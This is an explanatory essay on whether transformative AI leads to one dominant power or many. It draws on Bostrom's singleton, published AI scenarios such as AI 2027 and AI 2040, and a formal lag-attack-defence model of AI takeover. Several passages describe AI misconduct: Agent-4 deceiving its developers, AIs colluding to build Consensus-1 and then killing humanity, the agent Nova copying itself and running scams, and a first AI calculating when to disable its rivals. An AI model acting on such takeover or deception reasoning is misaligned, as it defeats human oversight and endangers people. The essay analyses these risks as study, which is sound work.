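# One dominant AI power or many: war, concentration of power and the human-AI boundary after transformative AI

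## What do "unipolar" and "multipolar" mean here?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. People who expect it disagree about who would hold power afterwards. In a unipolar outcome, one actor can overrule all the others. In a multipolar outcome, there are two or more actors that no other actor can overrule, and they have to deal with one another by trade, treaty, threat or war. Both terms come from the study of international relations, where the poles are powerful states. Here a pole is any actor that no other can overrule, whether it is a state, a company, an AI system or a coalition.

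In a unipolar world, the ruler has no equal to fight, but nobody can remove a bad one. Rivals in a multipolar world can hold each other in check, but they can also go to war.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, especially his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes humans in nearly every field that matters. He suggests that the gap between it and us would be more like the gap between an ordinary person and a beetle than the gap between a genius and an ordinary person. Transformative AI need not reach that level. Software of roughly human ability might be enough to reorder an economy if it were cheap to run and copied many millions of times.

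Superintelligence could lead to a unipolar world by giving its owner what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. How large a lead that takes depends on the rivals at the time. A technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now, as Pivocajs, Leo and Pablo (2020) note in a wiki entry on the term.

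### The singleton

Having such an advantage is not the same as ruling. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In his definition, that agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

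This definition doesn't specify who decides, or how. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine so strong that nobody could thwart its plans. The oddest case is a universal moral code, which Bostrom counts as a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society, even though nobody is in charge. Such a code can spread to everyone if it tells its followers to favour each other. Once enough agents have adopted it, and can detect and punish cheats, the holdouts may do better by joining.

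These arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain from restraint but anyone who held back alone would lose out. Bostrom thinks a singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that the people living under it hardly noticed.

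The concept of a singleton is so broad that the claim "a singleton would be safe" means little until someone specifies which kind. Bostrom himself says singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and he worries most about what happens when one goes bad. In a world of separate states, a ruinously governed country loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, its neighbours intervene, and would-be reformers can copy what works elsewhere. None of these checks would apply to a bad singleton, because no society would exist outside it.

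The moral code also makes the word "unipolar" harder to apply. Ten equal states under a self-enforcing code would form a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but a diplomat would still see ten poles. The states could act together to overrule any one of them, though no state could overrule the rest. Such a world is somewhere between unipolar and multipolar.

### The United States, in 1945 and after 1991

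Two cases from American history help to define the terms. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years. It could in theory have threatened or carried out strikes on the industry of any country that tried to build a bomb, as Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated. Instead it proposed the much milder Baruch plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have taken charge of nuclear technology and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote him.

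Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might hold back in this position. Conquest by nuclear war would have caused appalling destruction, states rarely risk everything for a large gain, and people hesitate to take irreversible, unprecedented steps. Conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and disenfranchise the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and so on. An AI that acts as a single agent would not face this last problem and might not face the others. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would be more likely to use that lead to form a singleton.

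People dispute whether the United States had such an advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, one participant objected that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* (2011) also differs from Bostrom. It treats the years 1945 to 1949 as bipolar or as an unbalanced multipolarity, because Soviet superiority on land in Eurasia offset American strength. If people still disagree about this case after the fact, an AI developer or its rivals could easily misjudge whether a lead is decisive.

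The world after the Cold War is the clearer case. According to Monteiro, the United States had a military ten times as powerful as any other, close to half of the world's defence spending and an ocean-going navy stronger than all the others combined. He calls this world unipolar because it had one great power with no competitor. He also calls it anarchical, meaning that the leading state's power was incomplete and other states kept considerable freedom of action. Eight of them (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom) had nuclear weapons, which gave them a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the United States.

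The United States was the only great power, but it was not a singleton because it lacked both of the powers in Bostrom's definition. It could not levy taxes in Brazil or redraw the border between India and Pakistan. It also could not rule out a threat to its own existence while Russia kept its nuclear arsenal. Monteiro does credit it with a chance of a successful disarming first strike on Russia, but that falls far short of control.

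The world of the 1990s was multipolar by the stricter test used here, because several states could refuse the strongest one. The poles need not be equally strong. An essay from the Cato Institute notes that Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles, though each was far weaker than the strongest state of its time.

The difference between the two tests matters for how we use evidence about American predominance. Monteiro would call a state that controlled the external behaviour of all others a hegemon, at the head of a hierarchy, and he says his theory of unipolarity would no longer apply to it. The evidence about American predominance therefore concerns a strong leader among states that could still say no. We may be able to learn something from this evidence about a world ruler backed by superintelligence, but the inference needs care.

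### How many AIs, how many controllers, and who is in charge

When people argue about unipolar and multipolar outcomes, they often conflate how many AI systems there are, how many actors control them, and whether humans or AIs are in charge.

The number of AI systems alone tells us very little about whether a world is unipolar or multipolar. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. A billion such copies could pool their databases periodically, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. For the purposes of war and politics, all these copies would be one actor.

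The people who build a technology don't necessarily control it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. Scientists and engineers designed the weapon, but the US military directed them, the government directed the military, and the government answered to American voters. Bostrom estimates that those voters made up about a tenth of the world's adults at the time.

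The most useful treatment of this for AI is a forum essay by Matthew Barnett, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*. Barnett separates three things that people mean when they call AI concentrated:

- Development: how far a few companies or governments produce the leading models.
- Service provision: how few organisations run those models and sell access to them. A handful of developers could license their models to many independent hosts.
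- Control: who decides what the AIs actually do. At one extreme every major system obeys the US president. At the other, billions of users each direct their own, or billions of separate AI agents each pursue goals of their own.

When Barnett wrote, he saw clear signs of concentration in development and moderately strong evidence of it in service provision, but control still looked diffuse. One person could therefore correctly describe the industry as highly concentrated while another correctly described it as highly decentralised.

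One reader objected that the three form a chain. Whoever has the hardware and the software can cut everyone else off, and the reader expected this to happen once AI abilities began to climb steeply. Barnett compared the situation to renting servers. Amazon has the final say over its machines, but it depends on its customers' money, so it lets them run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could similarly bind an AI provider, and the AIs themselves might resist a breach. He conceded that outsiders can misjudge who is in control, and that a government able to nationalise the companies may have had control all along.

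His answer holds as long as providers need their customers. Transformative AI might create companies whose own AIs could make most of what they wanted to buy, and those companies would need customers much less. Even so, the distinction still holds. Control determines the number of poles, and the other two kinds of concentration matter because they may let someone take control later.

The remaining question is whether humans or AIs are in charge. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith offers a workable convention in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He counts nations and corporations as human because people are a central part of them, but adds that this does not make them harmless. The line between human and AI control will not always be sharp. For example, a president who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts is only formally in charge.

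With those cautions, two of the questions form a simple table. Forum writers supply examples for the top row. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a story in which a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence first, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions the uncontrolled breakout of a single AI. The bottom row draws on Barnett's and Carlsmith's descriptions of divided control.

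| | Humans in control | AIs in control |
|---|---|---|
| One pole | One state builds superintelligence in secret and uses its lead to rule the world. | One AI escapes its developers and overrules every human institution. |
| Many poles | Several states and companies direct their own AIs, and none can overrule the rest. | Many AIs of similar strength compete and bargain with each other, and humans have no say. |

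None of the cells is good or bad by definition. The top right cell includes both Bostrom's friendly superintelligent machine and a machine that has no use for people. How good or bad an outcome is depends largely on whether the AIs are aligned, meaning that their goals fit what the people they answer to intend.

The bottom right cell is the easiest to overlook. Carlsmith worries that practically all humans could permanently lose power, and he points out that many AIs could bring this about as well as one. He notes that chimpanzees are powerless beside humans even though no single person or institution rules the earth. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if nearly all of the most capable AIs sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. Barnett argues that if many users and organisations steer AIs towards different ends, a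 single misaligned agent more powerful than the rest of the world becomes a much less pressing risk. That seems right, but it doesn't address the risk from many AIs that Carlsmith describes.

Having many developers would not guarantee a mix of good and bad systems either. Carlsmith observes that if alignment is technically hard, it is hard for everyone, so separate projects may fail in the same way without any contact between them.

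He thinks the chimpanzee comparison is limited, because people shape the AIs they build, whereas chimpanzees did not steer human evolution. Misaligned AIs might also obstruct one another, and humans might have well-behaved AIs on their side. So having many poles neither ensures that humans stay in power nor makes it inevitable that they lose it.

### What the comparison is about

The two outcomes may differ in three respects, one of which is war. A world with one pole cannot have a war between poles, but the ruler may still fight those who resist it, and weaker parties may fight each other.

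Concentration of power means that control over decisions affecting everyone passes into very few hands. The number of poles is only a rough guide to this. Ten poles, each ruled by a dictator, would leave ten people deciding for the whole world, while a single democratic pole could give everyone a vote. Any such concentration would be far more serious with lock-in, where a set of rulers or values becomes practically impossible to change.

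The last is the boundary between humans and AIs, which the table treats as fixed. People might merge with machines, joining their bodies or minds to them through implants, other augmentation or uploading (copying a mind into a computer). Humans and AIs might also form mixed camps, which are political or economic alliances that include both and oppose other such alliances. One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a human mind that is uploaded, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then takes over the world. This example fits neither column of the table.

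## Which scenarios have analysts drawn?

A scenario is a story about how the future could go, detailed enough that readers can check whether each step follows from the one before. Analysts have written many about transformative AI, and these differ in how many powers are left at the end. In most, one power tends to be left if one project improves its AI much faster than its rivals can, and several if the rivals keep up.

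### Bostrom, Hanson and Tegmark

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on what happens if no project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Several groups develop machine intelligence at about the same time, or the technology leaks between them. Anyone with the hardware can copy digital workers as easily as we copy software, and their numbers grow until wages fall towards the cost of running one. The economy grows enormously, and people who own land or shares may do very well, but those who lived on their wages need support from relatives, charities or the state.

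Bostrom allows that this multipolar world could later come under a single power. One power might make a later breakthrough and gain the advantage that nobody had the first time. Copy clans could also outgrow any human organisation, because their members would spend little effort on policing each other. Or the powers might unite by treaty.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a more specific scenario in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Engineers learn to upload human minds as emulations, or "ems". Employers want the best workers and can copy them at will, so most ems are copies of fewer than a thousand people. They live in a few dense cities and typically think about a thousand times faster than humans do. Their economy doubles every month or so, and the age lasts perhaps a year or two by the human calendar.

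Hanson assumes that many firms and cities can buy the technology and that no government holds them back, so competition keeps this world multipolar. Ordinary humans can't earn a living by working, but they own much of the capital at the start and retire on the returns. Their income depends on the ems respecting human property. Hanson thinks they would, because the same laws would protect their own. The ems make the line between humans and AIs hard to draw, because they remember human childhoods but run on machines.

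The physicist Max Tegmark sketches twelve futures in *Life 3.0*, published in 2017. In several, a single superintelligent AI rules. It is a benevolent dictator in one, with strict rules that most people accept, and a zookeeper in another, keeping some humans for its own purposes. Tegmark also describes an "enslaved god" that humans confine and exploit, which gives power to whoever controls it. One power could also dominate without superintelligence. In the future he names after Orwell's *1984*, a surveillance state permanently bans the research that would lead to superintelligence.

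Tegmark's libertarian utopia keeps power spread out. The Earth has zones for machines only, zones for humans only, and mixed zones where humans live beside robots, cyborgs and uploads. The arrangement depends on property rights, and many humans have grown rich by selling land to machines. Tegmark acknowledges that the machines are far more capable than the humans, whose property is safe only as long as the machines choose to respect it. In his egalitarian utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads live together without private property. This world has no superintelligence and might not survive if one appeared.

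### AI 2027 and its two endings

More recent scenarios describe events year by year and involve real countries. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit research group. The group's executive director, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, told Lawfare that the scenario was a forecast. At each point, the authors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next.

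In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. China steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months means a large gap in ability. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

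In the race ending, the committee carries on because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals. Both countries build robot factories and weapons very quickly, until the American and Chinese AIs help broker a peace. The AIs propose to replace themselves with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which would enforce the treaty on both sides. Neither government realises that its AI is misaligned and that Consensus-1 will serve a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. It later keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures that approve of whatever it does.

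In the slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way. According to the summary in TBPN Digest (2025), the United States centralises its computing power, brings in outside researchers, and returns to AI designs whose written reasoning humans can read. The researchers can then catch misalignment as it appears, and the result is a superintelligence aligned with the committee. China's AI is also superintelligent, but it is weaker and misaligned, and the American side gives it a share of the resources in space in exchange for its cooperation. China's AI later helps to bring down the Chinese government, and the world's countries join a federation that the United States effectively controls.

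Both endings therefore begin with two rival powers and finish with one. In the first, the two AIs merge their interests at the expense of both countries. In the second, the stronger side absorbs the weaker without a major war. Humans do far better in the second, but the superintelligence answers to a small committee, and the outcome depends on its members using that power well. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, sums up the scenario's likely outcomes as "oligarchy or extinction" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

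In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi compares the slowdown ending to a desperate last throw in American football and says it was included to show that a good result was possible in theory, not as advice.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's next long scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It assumes that the US government makes good choices and tries to work out how everyone else would respond. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

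*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) sets out the plot year by year. In 2027 Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal to China. China accepts because it shares many of the American worries about AI and, as Astral Codex Ten points out, it is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

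Neither side trusts the other, so the deal begins with things that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and chipmakers declare what they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Most of the world then joins.

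Research restarts in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo explains in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026):

- Buy time. AI improves each year, but nobody lets AIs redesign themselves at full speed.
- Make research transparent. Companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that a few chief executives or one president can't control all the most capable systems.
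- Keep progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it get destroyed, and the race resumes from roughly where it stopped.

The third principle makes the outcome multipolar. It follows largely from the first two, because a leader that can't get far ahead or keep secrets soon has competitors.

For the fourth, the authors propose "mutually assured compute destruction", an adaptation of nuclear deterrence. Each country builds its new data centres where the other could most easily seize them, China in Canada and the United States in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, each would destroy its own machines rather than let the other take them. One critic quoted by thezvi doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms.

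Unequal growth could still produce a single dominant power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%. The ratio between them would rise by a quarter each year, so if they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times the size of the Chinese one after ten years. In this scenario, the two countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties can monitor. Hamamoto reports an agreed split of computing power and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

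The deal has to achieve its purpose before a secret project can use hidden chips to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander estimates that inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips, and he reports the team's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain such an advantage with them. The deal also has to achieve its purpose before it collapses for political reasons, as several nuclear agreements did.

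In 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the countries pause there. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where systems from other companies and countries watch them. Around 2040, once humans trust them, the AIs take over what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Humans can no longer shut the AIs down.

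This makes the final stage hard to classify. The United States and China remain separate states with their own policies, but neither can start a nuclear war against the AIs' wishes. If those AIs act together, they look much like Bostrom's singleton.

Most people in the story become rich and stop working. But even in this scenario, the authors' best case, money is spread much less evenly than control over AI. Every American adult receives a dividend that starts at $45,000 in 2032 and reaches about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The authors call the gap a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair.

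### The other plans and their odds

Plan A is one of several choices open to the American president in 2029. Hamamoto describes the rest from the scenario's appendix and supplements.

Under Plan B, the United States merges its leading AI projects under the president, forms a coalition, and sabotages China's programme to gain time for safety work. This is a deliberate attempt to create a single dominant power. The rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AIs and moving towards war.

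Plan C begins with talks that fail because the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading American company pauses briefly and uses part of its lead to work on safety. The scenario refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation.

Plan D is the race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. Getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, and the plan leads into the race ending. The authors fear misaligned AI, a president or chief executive who becomes a dictator, and a third world war. They expect China, Russia, India, Europe and Brazil to realise in time that the United States might soon dominate them.

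Plan S halts frontier AI indefinitely. Existing models keep running, but governments ban research into better algorithms, and no new AI power emerges. The authors are sympathetic, and one of them wrote in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". But they worry that the ban would break down within a decade or so and another race would follow. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Plan A would probably fail as written. According to thezvi, though, he told readers that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

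Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. The middle three columns below show his estimates, as Hamamoto reports them. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to an AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
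|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate | counted under "other" |

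Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Other statements from the group differ a little. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and report that Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A goes ahead.

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, with estimates ranging from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Thomas Larsen, who led the project). These estimates are about American policy and don't directly give the odds of one dominant power or many, because a race could end with several powers surviving and a slowdown could collapse.

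### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The European scenarios give companies and middle-sized powers a larger role. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced AI. The second criterion is about who develops AI, which, as Barnett pointed out, is not the same as who controls it.

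In the Plateau scenario, developers run short of good training data and investors lose patience. Small, cheap models spread everywhere. In one ending, people get used to useful tools during a calm period. In the other, a breakthrough model reaches the public, a research collective soon removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated hacking. Power is widely spread in both endings, but AI hardly becomes transformative.

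In Big AI, the cost of chips and the advantage of having existing customers leave three American companies with about 85% of the world market for advanced systems. In the Silicon Blackmail ending, the companies threaten to withdraw from Europe over a data protection law, and the European Union backs down. The companies then use similar threats to play American states off against each other. Elections continue, but governments avoid laws that might provoke the companies. A few firms have become poles of power without conquest, by making themselves indispensable.

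In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, mostly through scams, before its developer shuts it down. The accident frightens the public, and governments start to cooperate. In one ending, researchers find a reliable way to detect deception in AIs, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses a few companies. In the other, alignment lags behind. The United States and China keep the best models from the public but go on developing them, and military programmes continue in secret. A new American president then approves a limited pilot, China copies it within days, and generals on both sides treat it as a race. Both endings have several state powers, and they differ largely in whether the safety research succeeds.

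In Arms Race, the United States and China both set up secret state projects. China steals American models and catches up by mid-2027, then falls behind again because its infrastructure is weaker. China's president fears that superhuman AI would let the United States neutralise China's nuclear weapons, so he offers a pause on military AI linked to restraint over Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot verify the deal. In the Hot War ending, Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, and drones destroy the island's chip factories. The other ending, Multipolar World, is an uneasy balance between mistrustful blocs.

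In this scenario, the prospect of a single dominant power causes much of the conflict. China acts while both sides are still strong because its leaders expect it to be weaker later. The same rivalry can also settle into a stand-off, so the scenario supports no simple conclusion about whether having several major powers leads to war.

The fifth scenario is a rapid takeoff driven by AIs that improve themselves, the same premise as *AI 2027*.

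### How far to trust a scenario

A good scenario shows that a path is coherent. Kokotajlo calls testing a plan this way "scenario scrutiny" and argues in Lawfare that many plans prove unworkable once someone writes out how they would work. The exercise has exposed a weakness in his own plan, *AI 2040*, in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now regrets this because he thinks serious American regulation would be easier to achieve before the deal and would make the deal more likely.

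A scenario cannot show how probable its path is. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but also gives it another way to be wrong. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. Even people who signed the same scenario can disagree widely about the odds. For Plan C, Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, while their co-author Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

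Plan A also mixes hopes with forecasts. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates them. Outsiders dispute the premises too. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute regards growth of 50% in a single year as close to fantasy, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thought the US government would probably just take over the AI companies. Such a takeover would give the president far more power than Plan A does.

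The scenarios are not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The same team wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, and the Centre for Future Generations sought informal feedback from existing scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Shared assumptions may explain why rivalry between the United States and China drives so many of the plots.

The comparison below also shows that the older books feature many uploads and cyborgs, whereas the recent scenarios mostly keep humans and AIs apart. This is partly because the recent scenarios cover so few years. When a reader asked why Plan S left out the enhancement of human intelligence, one of its authors replied that substantially raising the whole world's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years. He also feared that enhanced people might build superintelligence faster. The recent scenarios are therefore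 weak evidence about whether humans and machines would merge later.

| Scenario | Poles | Who is in control | War | How humans fare | Human-AI boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's multipolar chapter | Many, perhaps one later | Owners of machines at first, perhaps AIs later | Possible | Owners of capital can prosper, wage earners need support | Uploads may work beside other digital minds |
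| Hanson's age of em | Many cities and groups of copies | Ems | Not central to the story | Retired, living on investments | Blurred, since ems are copies of human minds |
| Tegmark's libertarian utopia | Many | Mostly superintelligent machines | None while property rights hold | Often rich, but not secure | Blurred by cyborgs and uploads |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One | An AI | None | Well cared for under strict rules | Clear between ruler and ruled |
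| AI 2027, race ending (follows Plan D) | Two, then one | Misaligned AIs | Arms race, then an AI attack on humanity | Nearly all die | Human-like creatures replace people |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending (follows Plan C) | Two, then one | A small committee with an aligned AI | None between the great powers | Prosperous, dependent on a few rulers | Clear |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Several, with AIs guarding the peace from 2040 | Humans make policy, AIs control the weapons | None | Rich, mostly without jobs, very unequal between countries | Clear |
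| Plan B | The United States tries to become the only one | The US president | Sabotage, high risk of war | Uncertain | Not central to the story |
| Plan S | Several states | Humans | None while the ban holds | Much as today, with existing AI | Clear |
| Plateau | Many | Humans | Cybercrime in one ending | Adapt gradually or live with constant hacking | AI remains a tool |
| Big AI | States and a few companies | Company leaders constrain governments | None | Richer on average, with many jobs lost | Clear |
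| Diplomacy | Several states | Governments and licensed companies | None, but secret military programmes | Prosperous in one ending, anxious in the other | Clear |
| Arms Race | Two, or several blocs | Governments, with heavily automated armed forces | War over Taiwan in one ending, a stand-off in the other | Jobs lost, and war in one ending | Commanders defer to machines |

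## Which outcome is more likely?

Scenarios are a poor guide to the odds, so a model simple enough to put numbers into helps more. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer one in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that at least one AI arises that plans strategically and seeks power, and ask how likely it is that a single such AI ends up in control. Their contenders are AIs acting on their own goals, but much of the reasoning would also apply to a state or company that used an AI against its rivals.

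### The lag-attack-defence model

The first AI of this kind has a reason to strike early. A later AI of similar strength could obstruct its plans, so it gains by disabling the others before they can protect themselves. The second AI can foresee this and prepare. The result depends on timing, and the model has four durations:

- Takeoff time runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it is acting on its own goals and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
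- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and set up a defence.

An attack is any action that would permanently remove another actor's power if that actor had no defence in place. A finished defence stops every attack.

Start the clock when the first AI begins its takeoff. It can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second AI starts late, so its defence is ready only after the lag, its own takeoff and its defence time. The first AI therefore prevails if

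takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag time + defence time

Several AI powers survive only if an attack takes longer than the lag between the first and second AIs' takeoffs plus the time needed to defend. If the lag alone is longer than the attack time, the second AI loses before it finishes its takeoff. If defending takes longer than attacking, the first AI wins even with no lag.

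Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days. They assign a 92% probability to the cases in which either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. The first AI wins all of those cases and could also win some of the others, so its overall chance of winning is at least 92%.

### Two cases in days

The draft also models the uncertainty in each duration as a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a best guess. Here are two of its cases, in days, with the standard deviation in brackets as a measure of that uncertainty.

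| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | almost 100% |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.3% |

To get the second result, take the lag plus the defence time and subtract the attack time. The first AI wins if the answer is above zero. On average it is

15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days

If the three durations are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, even though we are subtracting one of them:

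√(3² + 1² + 3²) = √19 ≈ 4.36 days

The first AI wins only if the result is at least 12 days above its average, which is 12 ÷ 4.36, or about 2.75 standard deviations. A normal variable lands that far above its average about 0.3% of the time. In the first case, the average is 57 days above zero and the standard deviation is 3.3 days, so the first AI is practically certain to win.

These results are much more precise than our knowledge of the inputs. If we keep the averages of the second case but triple all three standard deviations, the chance of a single pole rises from 0.3% to about 18%. If we keep the original standard deviations and lengthen the lag from 15 to 30 days, the chance rises to about 75%. Nobody can estimate the lag between two future AIs to within two weeks, let alone the time one of them would need to disable the other. The model shows which quantities matter, but it can't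 supply the odds by itself.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue, provisionally, that both conditions favouring the first AI are fairly likely to hold. They use research into computer security to support one of these conditions, that defence takes longer than attack. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the resources to find one. The defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw that the attacker found. But a defender with the resources to find all hundred leaves the attacker with nothing to use. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides put little effort into finding flaws, and defenders may gain it when both put in a lot. Two very capable AIs could put in a great deal, so this evidence supports the prediction of one dominant AI power less strongly than it first appears to.

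The lag between the leading project and the next depends on how many projects there are and how smoothly AI improves. If there are many projects, one is usually close behind the leader. If AI improves in sudden jumps, the first project to make a jump could be alone at that level for some time.

### What changes when the assumptions change

In the simplest version, the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose. If *p* is the chance of success as the AI sees it, it attacks when

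*p* × value of winning + (1 − *p*) × value of failing > value of not attacking

Suppose the first AI values winning at 100, living alongside its rival at 40 and a failed attack at 20. It will attack if its chance of success is above 25%. If harsh retaliation lowered the value of failure to −100, it would need a chance above 70%. The draft suggests that winning would be worth far more than coexistence, and coexistence only a little more than failure. The first AI would therefore usually attack unless failure carried a heavy penalty, such as lost trade, retaliation or a long war. The second AI would nearly always defend, because a wasted defence is a small loss compared with permanent defeat.

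The possibility that the second AI attacks matters less. When the leader is defending itself, the attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. The leader may also strike first while the second AI prepares.

Uncertainty about who is ahead helps the weaker side more. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe an AI that is sure there is a six-month gap between it and its rival but thinks it is as likely to be behind as ahead. Attacking looks less promising to this AI, and an attack by its rival looks more likely, so it has more reason to defend.

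Having more contenders also makes a single pole less likely, because the first AI has to beat all of them and divide its resources between the attacks. If it had an 80% chance against each of five rivals, and the five contests were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 33%. The contests might not be independent, because five AIs built in nearly the same way could share a flaw that lets the first AI defeat them all at once. The number of rivals therefore matters less than how different they are. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many different AIs might be harder to align by the same method.

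Most of their draft also leaves out bargaining. The second AI could offer concessions to avoid an attack, but the first could take them and attack later, probably from a stronger position. Large gains from trade might give the first AI a reason to keep the agreement, which would make several poles more likely to survive. Bargaining can also reduce the number of poles, as a deal between two AIs does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

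The most doubtful result is that takeoff time cancels out, because it depends on both AIs taking equally long to take off. Suppose that, in the second case above, the first AI completes its takeoff in 20 days and the second needs 40. The first can attack on day 50, and the second isn't ready until day 58, so the first now wins. An aligned AI might be the slower one if the precautions needed to align it took time or reduced its ability.

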